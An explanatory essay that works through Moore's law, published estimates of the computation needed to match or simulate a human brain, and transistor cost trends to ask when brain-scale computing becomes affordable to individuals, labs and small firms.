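# Moore's law and whether falling hardware costs would make brain-scale computing affordable to small actors

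## Moore's law and the arithmetic of affording a brain-scale computer

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (microscopic electronic switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the long fall in the price of computation. Since the 1980s, forecasters have extrapolated that fall to predict when a machine with the processing power of a human brain would cost a million dollars, or a thousand. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, records the standard objection that a machine also needs software, and that the right software may be very hard to write. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and argued the point separately. The hardware forecast can still be judged on its own, and it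 rests on a short calculation.

### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore was head of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) in a trade magazine. He argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But each extra component also adds a chance of a defect, and beyond some number so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number that minimized cost per component at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend, since according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* he had drawn his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

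The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, split the growth into three factors. Under the annual doubling law, complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into each unit of area. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100 unexplained. Moore credited the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", mainly designers no longer wasting area on isolation and wiring. The densest memory chips of 1975 had little waste left to remove, and he guessed that cleverness could yield at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

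Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, named the trend Moore's law. The Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy because chipmakers adopted it as a schedule and set their engineers the task of keeping up with it, though physics doesn't guarantee that they will.

### More transistors, cheaper transistors, cheaper computation

The term "Moore's law" covers three claims. The narrowest is that chips hold more and more transistors. The second, which was Moore's own interest in 1965, is that each transistor costs less. The third is that a given amount of computation costs less, and forecasts about brain-scale computing depend on this one. The usual measure is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjustment for inflation.

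For decades, transistors became smaller, cheaper and faster together. James explains in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that each new process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, cut a transistor's width and length by about 30%. About twice as many transistors therefore fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), and the cost of each fell by 20 to 30% a year. Smaller transistors could also run faster for the same power per unit of area, as Moore had noted in 1965, so the cost of computation fell even faster than the cost of transistors. Physical limits then ended the simple link between a transistor's size and its performance.

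The three can diverge after that. If a factory doubles the number of transistors on a chip at double the price, density rises but no transistor gets cheaper. Chips can also become more expensive while computation becomes cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 of 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The seller's profit margin also affects the price of computation. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices while most buyers pay Nvidia's margin. Transistor counts don't measure price or performance, so when Epoch AI compared an older collection of graphics chips with Moore's law, it had to assume that doubling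 density doubles speed.

### Peak speed and sustained speed

The common unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of these per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A chip can do many more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. Scientific programs often use 64 bits per number, whereas AI programs can use 16 or fewer.

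Manufacturers quote peak speed, which a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Sustained speed, which is what a real program achieves, can be far lower. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s. On Linpack, a test that solves a large system of equations, it sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 80% of peak, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers. On HPCG, a test that needs much more traffic between processor and memory for each calculation, it sustained 0.022 exaflop/s. This was under 1% of peak but the best HPCG score in the world, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

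The low figure is the more relevant warning for large brain models, because their processors can sit idle waiting for data, and idle processors cost as much to buy as busy ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) identifies memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain.

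### Simulating a brain, emulating one, or matching what it does

A neuron is a cell specialized for sending and receiving signals. It receives them mostly through branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fiber called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Modelers often reduce the strength of this effect to a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons.

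A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and most estimates put the number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000. In simple models, synapses therefore account for most of the memory and computation, because the computer has to store data for each one and do some arithmetic whenever a spike arrives.

"Brain-scale computing" means either enough processing power and memory to run a model with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, or enough processing power to match the brain's estimated capacity. Such a machine might be useful for three quite different projects.

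A brain simulation models brain activity at some level of detail. It need not copy anyone's brain, and it can use statistics to fill in the wiring. Whole brain emulation is far more demanding. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning a particular brain and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. In its terms, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

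A generic brain simulation and an emulation of one person may need the same computer if both are equally detailed. The emulation also needs data from a scan of that person's brain, which cheaper chips do not provide.

The remaining project is to match the brain's abilities without copying how it works. Carlsmith defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. A machine that does this as well as a person has matched the person on that task, however it works inside. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, but simulating the brain in detail could require vastly more.

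### The affordability formula

Suppose a task needs C operations per second, a dollar buys M operations per second today, the buyer has B dollars, and price-performance doubles every T years. After t years a dollar buys M × 2^(t/T). The buyer can afford the machine once B × M × 2^(t/T) reaches C, and solving for t gives the wait:

**wait in years = T × log2(C / (B × M))**

The shortfall, C / (B × M), is how many times more computing power the buyer needs than they can afford today. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If the shortfall is below 1, the calculated wait is negative and the buyer can already afford the machine.

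In a hypothetical case where the affordable machine is 1,000 times too slow, closing the gap takes almost exactly ten doublings. How long they take depends on T, and the last two columns show what happens if the estimate of C is too low.

| Doubling time | Wait for a 1,000-fold shortfall | Added wait if C is twice as large | Added wait if C is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 17 years | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |
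| 2.2 years | 22 years | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 5 years | 17 years |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023. If the doubling time rose to five years, the wait would grow by 33 years. At the faster pace, an error in C would add as much to the wait only if C were too low by a factor of more than 600,000. The wait is more sensitive to errors in T because it is proportional to T but depends only on the logarithm of C, B and M.

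This is reassuring only if errors in C are modest, and for the brain they may be large. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, a range of about 13 doublings, or some 23 years at the faster pace.

Sandberg and Bostrom used the same reasoning, and their results depend heavily on the assumed trend. For one fairly simple brain model requiring 10^18 FLOP/s, they estimated that a $1 million budget would be enough in either 2019 or 2042. The early date assumes that computing improves tenfold every 3.7 years, as supercomputers had been doing, and the late date assumes 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers. The early date is also earlier because it starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that they say cost about $100 million, far more than the budget. Using their separate estimate of supercomputer performance per dollar would move 2019 to about 2026, leaving a gap of about 16 years,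 most of it due to the difference in trends.

In the formula, M is usually based on peak speeds, so a program that sustains 1% of peak faces a shortfall 100 times larger, which adds 11 years at 1.7 years per doubling. C is normally set for a model that runs as fast as a living brain. A researcher who can accept a slowdown factor of 1,000, so that one second of brain activity takes 1,000 seconds to compute, needs only a thousandth of the speed but just as much memory. Memory has its own price and doubling time, so it needs a separate calculation, and the computer becomes affordable only at the later of the two dates. The formula also treats T as constant, which it may not be.

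### Budgets, and why the number of buyers matters

The table below lists four budgets that cover the range of possible buyers. A small actor is a person, laboratory or small firm with about $1,000 to $1 million to spend, which corresponds to the first three rows.

The speeds are based on Epoch AI's average for AI chips sold at the end of 2025, about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so this is equivalent to roughly 9 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar.

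| Budget | Typical buyer | Peak 16-bit operations per second | Years behind the $1 billion buyer, if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | A person | 9 × 10^13 | 34 |
| $100,000 | A laboratory | 9 × 10^15 | 23 |
| $1 million | A small firm | 9 × 10^16 | 17 |
| $1 billion | A state or large company | 9 × 10^19 | 0 |

These are peak speeds, and the prices cover only the chips, not the servers or electricity. The top row is notional, because its budget would buy only a thirtieth of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The last column is more reliable, since it depends only on the ratio between budgets and the doubling time T, and holds for any value of C. If T were five years, a person would trail a state by a century.

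Forecasters care about these gaps because a technology with five owners poses different problems from the same technology with fifty thousand. Computing for AI is now heavily concentrated. TOP500, as quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, put the share of five large US cloud companies at an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. A government can find out what such companies are running by sending inspectors to a limited number of very large buildings, but it could not inspect every laboratory that owns a rack of machines. More owners would also mean more competition, which weakens any one company's control over the technology and makes it harder for all of them to agree on restraint. The chance that at least one owner is reckless or malicious would also increase. The stakes could be unusually high with brain emulation, since Sandberg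 and Bostrom expected brains that can be copied to have an immense economic impact.

Cheaper computing does not by itself close the gap between large and small buyers. When a brain-scale machine first costs $1,000, a buyer with $1 billion will be able to afford a million of them.

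## How much computation a human brain needs

In the affordability formula, C is the number of operations per second that a brain-scale computer must perform. Published estimates for the human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43. Much of this spread arises because some estimates are for matching the brain's abilities and others are for simulating its biology, which takes far more computation at the level of molecules than at the level of cells.

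Estimates that address the same question can still use different inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom collected earlier estimates, including one from 1999 in which Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, puts the average firing rate at about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 with that rate, at one calculation per spike, gives only 10^13 to 10^14. Sandberg and Bostrom also list a figure of 10^28 from Tuszynski, who counted the states of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and assumed that they switch every nanosecond. If microtubules don't compute anything, that figure is irrelevant to how much computation a brain needs.

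### Adding up the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer. He assumes that the right software exists and that memory and bandwidth are sufficient.

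He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signaling in enough detail to preserve the brain's performance. The reasoning is that events inside a cell affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the cell sends. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore stand in for the cell, whatever chemistry it leaves out.

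Carlsmith assumes the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The simplest model needs about one operation per arrival, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. He allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across all neurons.

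Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, because many of the changes involved are slow and a computer could calculate them less often than it processes spikes. He still calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. The brain also uses other signals, such as slower chemical messages and signals from cells that are not neurons. Carlsmith expects these to add little to the total, even if some matter a great deal to how the brain works, because they are slower than spikes, less precise in where they act, less common, or less clearly relevant to performance.

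The main weakness of this estimate is that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, so nobody knows which details a model can safely omit. The estimate may also be too high. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modeling each one separately may be unnecessary, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch as an engineer could. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, though he admits that his interviewees may have favored a lower figure too.

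### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job software can already roughly do, then scales up the computation that software needs to the size of the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its function is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

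But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of its output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such a network for the whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. That implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low, since the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

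Carlsmith repeated the exercise with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to recognize images as well as a person. His middle case assumes 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and 100 times more computing. Multiplying 10^10 by 100 and dividing by the share of the brain's neurons gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Less and more demanding guesses give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

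Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so it is hard to say how much of its work a program that labels pictures does. Others have drawn firmer conclusions from such comparisons. The engineer Eric Drexler, quoted in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, holds that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

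### Limits from energy and communication

The energy needed to erase information may limit how much computation the brain can perform. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. An ideal computer using the same power could perform that many floating-point operations per second if each erased one bit. The limit falls to about 10^21 if each operation erases eight bits, and to about 10^19 if the computer performs operations the way today's multiplier circuits do.

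This ceiling limits what a computer could do with 20 watts, rather than what it would need to match a brain. A brain doesn't have to use floating-point operations, and reproducing a single low-energy physical event in a neuron might take many of them. In theory, a machine can even perform complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the brain's requirement is far below the ceiling, partly because of how much energy they expect its cells to use for each useful step. He agrees that a requirement above the ceiling is unlikely but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

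The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, estimates processing speed from how fast information moves through a system. A well-designed system should roughly balance the two, since excess capacity in either is wasted. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Carlsmith's employer, made a loose estimate of the brain's communication capacity and found it no better than that of Nvidia's V100 chip, which suggests that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts counted spikes crossing synapses as steps through a network, at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

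The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Both rely on the ratio of communication to calculation in machines designed for other purposes, and brains may not have the same ratio. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

### What the four methods support

Carlsmith used these methods to reach his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain's performance takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Both figures are personal judgments. The four methods also provide less support than four independent methods would, because they all depend on the same poor understanding of how the brain processes information.

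The chips that $1 million buys have a peak speed 90 times higher than Carlsmith's central estimate, which is encouraging for a small actor. But the estimate covers only running the finished software, and training it can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

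### The cost of simulating the biology

A simulation can't skip a mechanism just because another program could do the same job without it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore organized their estimates by how much biology the model includes. They multiplied the number of things the computer must update by the operations per update and the time steps per simulated second. The totals below are for simulating a human brain in real time.

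| What the model tracks | Things to update | Steps per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 groups | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels (electrophysiology) | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
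| Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The total for spiking neurons covers the type of simulation most like those people run today. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10 operations per update. Multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 operations and 1,000 steps gives 10^19, ten times their printed total of 10^18. The printed total would be correct if each connection took one operation per step and only the neurons took ten, because the neurons would then add only 10^15 (10^11 × 10 × 10^3).

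The electrophysiology model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, small sections that each have their own voltage. With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15 compartments. At 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, the total is 10^22 operations per second. But the roadmap lists 1,000 operations per compartment per *millisecond*, which, read literally, is a million per second and gives a total of 10^21.

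The lower reading has some outside support. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that a detailed model needs 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) therefore uses 1.2 million operations per second for one neuron. An appendix to the roadmap also cites Izhikevich but appears to treat his 1,200 operations as a figure per second, which gives 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second for 10^15 compartments. Correcting the unit gives 1.2 × 10^21.

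Sandberg and Bostrom described all these totals as order-of-magnitude estimates and warned that they were debatable. A tenfold error matters less than the choice of how much detail to simulate. Their requirement for spiking neurons is 11 times the peak speed that $1 million buys, and their requirement for electrophysiology is about 110,000 times that speed.

Choosing how finely to simulate a brain means deciding where small details stop affecting larger patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a system with such a cutoff has scale separation. Computers have it, since a program can reproduce an old machine's logic without tracking the currents in its circuits, but predicting a turbulent fluid requires simulating the smallest swirls. Nobody knows where the brain's cutoff lies, or whether it has one. In one experiment cited in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, stimulating individual neurons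 influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behavior. If the brain had no cutoff above the level of atoms, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation would probably be infeasible in practice.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, participants favored simulating the brain at a level of detail between spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules. The computing required across that range varies by a factor of 10 million, or 23 doublings, which would take about 40 years at 1.7 years per doubling.

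### Models of a single neuron

The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is leaky integrate-and-fire. It treats the cell as a container that fills with incoming current and slowly leaks. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. Izhikevich's model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery, which lets it reproduce patterns such as bursts of spikes. Neither model describes the physical causes of a spike.

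The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes how channels in a neuron's membrane open and close with voltage, letting sodium and potassium ions through and so producing the spike. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. To capture events inside dendrites, researchers connect several Hodgkin-Huxley compartments so that each affects its neighbors' voltage. The table below gives the ranges that Zanichelli and colleagues report for simple models. Its last column multiplies the computation for each neuron by 86 billion neurons and leaves out synapses.

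| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Human brain, neurons only, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, with coarse time steps | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | about 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | about 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |

The amount of computation a neuron model needs depends on the accuracy required. Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond if the time steps are short, which removes much of its advantage over Hodgkin-Huxley. Published comparisons differ on which model is most efficient for a given accuracy.

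Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to regard even a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model as more detail than task performance requires. *The case for emulating insect brains* says that integrate-and-fire models are almost certainly too simple to be biologically realistic. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Carlsmith is concerned with matching the brain's performance, while the insect paper is concerned with reproducing its biology. The insect paper cites an estimate of 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly's brain, which ignores computation inside neurons. Giving each of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons a Hodgkin-Huxley model would raise the figure to about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

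### The 2025 estimates and the cost of synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for two versions of a human-scale brain simulation. The simpler version combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The other combines five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with synapses that weaken as spikes use up their resources, which recover over time. Following a method from a 2014 study by Skocik and Long, they counted the arithmetic operations in the model equations and multiplied by the estimated numbers of neurons and synapses. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic and a computer that updates everything at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds.

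The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emulating a human brain requires about 10^19 FLOP/s, and a mouse brain 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post written with the help of an AI model, gives 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain emulation with five compartments per neuron and attributes 98% of that to synapses.

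Those numbers account for most of the gap between this estimate and Carlsmith's. The post assumes 170 trillion synapses, so each one takes about 80,000 operations per second, or eight in each 0.1-millisecond step. Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, so at his firing rates a synapse needs between 0.1 and 100 operations per second. Nearly all the operations in the fixed-interval simulation go to synapses where no spike has just arrived.

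Using simpler neuron models therefore saves little computation. Even at one operation per synapse per step, the synapses alone would need 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, hundreds of times as much as the integrate-and-fire neurons attached to them. Event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, saves more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it could cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need continuous updating. The 2026 post estimates 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s after also allowing for 16-bit arithmetic and the computation needed for learning.

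Keeping track of events also takes computation, which can cancel the saving in a dense network with many spikes. Few of the programs that neuroscientists run on graphics chips support the technique. The continuous neurons also set a minimum of about 3 × 10^17, their 2% share of 1.4 × 10^19, and reducing the computation for synapses would not lower it.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) gives a rule of thumb, from the same research project, that a fairly simple digital neuron needs 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 9 × 10^16 and 9 × 10^17 operations per second. If the figure includes synapses, as it does in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), each synapse gets at most about 5,000 operations per second. That is too few to update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, so the rule of thumb is closer to the event-driven estimates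 than to the headline figure of 10^19.

All these figures count only the arithmetic in the equations, not the time that processors spend waiting for data.

### What dendrites and molecules could add

Neither version in the 2025 report includes long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. Both also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the more detailed version is not an upper bound. Schons holds that any viable emulation must include learning, modulatory systems and some non-neuronal cells.

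Dendrites are the most obvious reason to raise the estimate for individual neurons. They can produce local spikes and respond specially to inputs that arrive together, which a single-compartment model can't capture. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing Carlsmith, think that two to five compartments are enough for many of these effects, but the most detailed models use hundreds or thousands. Going from five compartments to 500 would raise the computation needed for neurons about a hundredfold, from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This would only triple the total for a fixed-interval simulation, where synapses otherwise account for most of the computation, but it would cancel most of the reduction in computation from using an event-driven one.

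A still higher estimate is based on a deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron. Carlsmith calculates that giving every neuron in the brain a network like this could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, as much as running more than 8,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. The result is evidence that a neuron's behavior is complicated, but weaker evidence about how much computation is needed to simulate it, because a general-purpose network can be an inefficient way to reproduce a system whose equations are already known.

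The 2026 post makes a different case for molecular detail, based on learning. It accepts that existing equations probably describe how neurons respond over milliseconds and seconds. But how a synapse changes over hours or days depends on gene activity and protein production, which standard learning models leave out. Some evidence that these processes are easily disrupted comes from drugs such as benzodiazepines, which impair memory formation. A model with slightly wrong learning rules might seem plausible for a few minutes and then behave less and less like the person it was supposed to copy.

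This doesn't necessarily mean that running a brain model would take the 10^25 FLOP/s in the roadmap's chemistry rows. Researchers might use experiments or molecular simulations to work out the rules, then give the model a summary of them that takes less computation. The post's author expects the field to do most of that work once, rather than repeat it for every brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see a similar role for simulations that follow individual atoms. These simulations can usually cover only billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the fastest machines, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

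Even if the model had to track concentrations directly, it could update the slowly changing ones less often. The roadmap's estimate of 10^25 assumes 10,000 updates per second for every substance in every compartment. One update per second would reduce the estimate to 10^21. But some chemical signaling is much faster than that, and nobody has shown which substances could safely be updated less often.

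### An experiment to find the necessary level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building a reference model with as much detail as possible, then simplifying it until its behavior noticeably changed. This would show which parts of the model matter, but not whether anything left out of it matters, so the final comparison has to be with a living animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same brain. They could then build several models of that individual, ranging from integrate-and-fire neurons to neurons with many compartments and added chemistry. Each model would have to control a virtual body and predict recordings not used to tune it, including the effects of switching particular neurons on or off with light. Researchers would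 look for the model that needs the least computation while keeping its errors no larger than the animal's own variation from trial to trial.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and says the project would help determine which structures are essential. Part of the test for this already exists in ZAPBench, a benchmark based on a zebrafish larva, in which models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the preceding 10 seconds. It has only one measurement per second, too few to show individual spikes, and a model that can't learn could still do well over such a short period. A convincing test would have to last for hours or days and include learning.

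The data for that test are not yet available. No one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at single-cell resolution, and the best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons. The methods that map synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapses change as the animal learns. Even if the test succeeded in a fly, the human figure would remain uncertain, since Schons considers it speculative to generalize from such small animals to larger brains.

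## How shrinking transistors made computing cheaper, and where that slowed

In the affordability formula, M is the computing speed that a dollar buys and T is the time it takes to double. For decades both depended mainly on how quickly chipmakers could shrink transistors. They build transistors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they process whole and then cut into chips. The cost of each transistor follows from the price of the wafer:

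**cost per transistor = wafer price / (wafer area × transistors per unit area × yield)**

Yield is the share of the wafer that ends up in working chips. If the yield and the wafer's price stay the same, a new process node that doubles the transistor density halves the cost per transistor. The cost still falls if the wafer's price rises by a smaller factor than the density.

For a long time wafer prices rose slowly. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), the economist Kenneth Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. New nodes needed more expensive equipment, but the industry periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost over more silicon, and yields improved. Flamm calculates that with a new node every three years and a constant cost per unit of area, transistors get 21% cheaper a year. In the mid-1990s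 nodes began to arrive every two years, helped by a shared industry roadmap that set out what equipment makers and chipmakers needed to have ready and when. The faster pace raised the expected fall in transistor costs to almost 30% a year.

Intel's move from the 130 nm node to the 90 nm node, between 2002 and 2004, is a typical case. According to figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, processing a unit of area became 1.09 times as expensive, but each transistor took up only 0.62 times as much area, so a transistor cost about a third less (1.09 × 0.62 ≈ 0.68). The area per transistor shrank by 38% instead of the ideal 50%, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become more complicated.

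By contrast, the same calculation shows that transistors got no cheaper in the move from 7 nm to 5 nm around 2020. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated that the price of a wafer from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC rose 82%, from $9,346 to $16,988, while the price of one large processor went from $233 to $238. Dividing wafer price by chip price implies about 40 good chips per wafer at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm, a 78% increase that almost offset the higher wafer price.

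One reason computing costs fell more slowly is that wafers stopped getting larger. The industry adopted 300 mm wafers in about 2002 and expected to move to 450 mm at the 22 nm node. Intel reached that node in 2012 without the larger wafers, and nobody had introduced them by 2020. Intel's processing cost per unit of area rose about 2.5-fold between the 130 nm and 14 nm nodes.

### Dennard scaling and the turn to many cores

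Until about 2004, buyers also got faster transistors that used no more power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out why in the 1970s. If designers reduce a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage by 30%, it switches in 30% less time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run about 40% faster. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage and by the clock rate. Capacitance also falls by 30%, so the new power is 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half the old. The transistor's area also halves, so the power per unit of area stays the same. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

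This only works if the voltage keeps falling, and at low voltages transistors no longer switch off completely. James describes how the gate, which turns the current on and off, loses control at very small sizes, so current leaks through and wastes power. Once designers could no longer cut the voltage, shrinking transistors and raising the clock rate together would have left power per transistor about the same and doubled the heat per unit of area with each generation. Clock rates stalled around 2003 and 2004 because removing the heat would have required expensive cooling. For years afterward, Intel's fastest processors ran at about 4 billion cycles per second.

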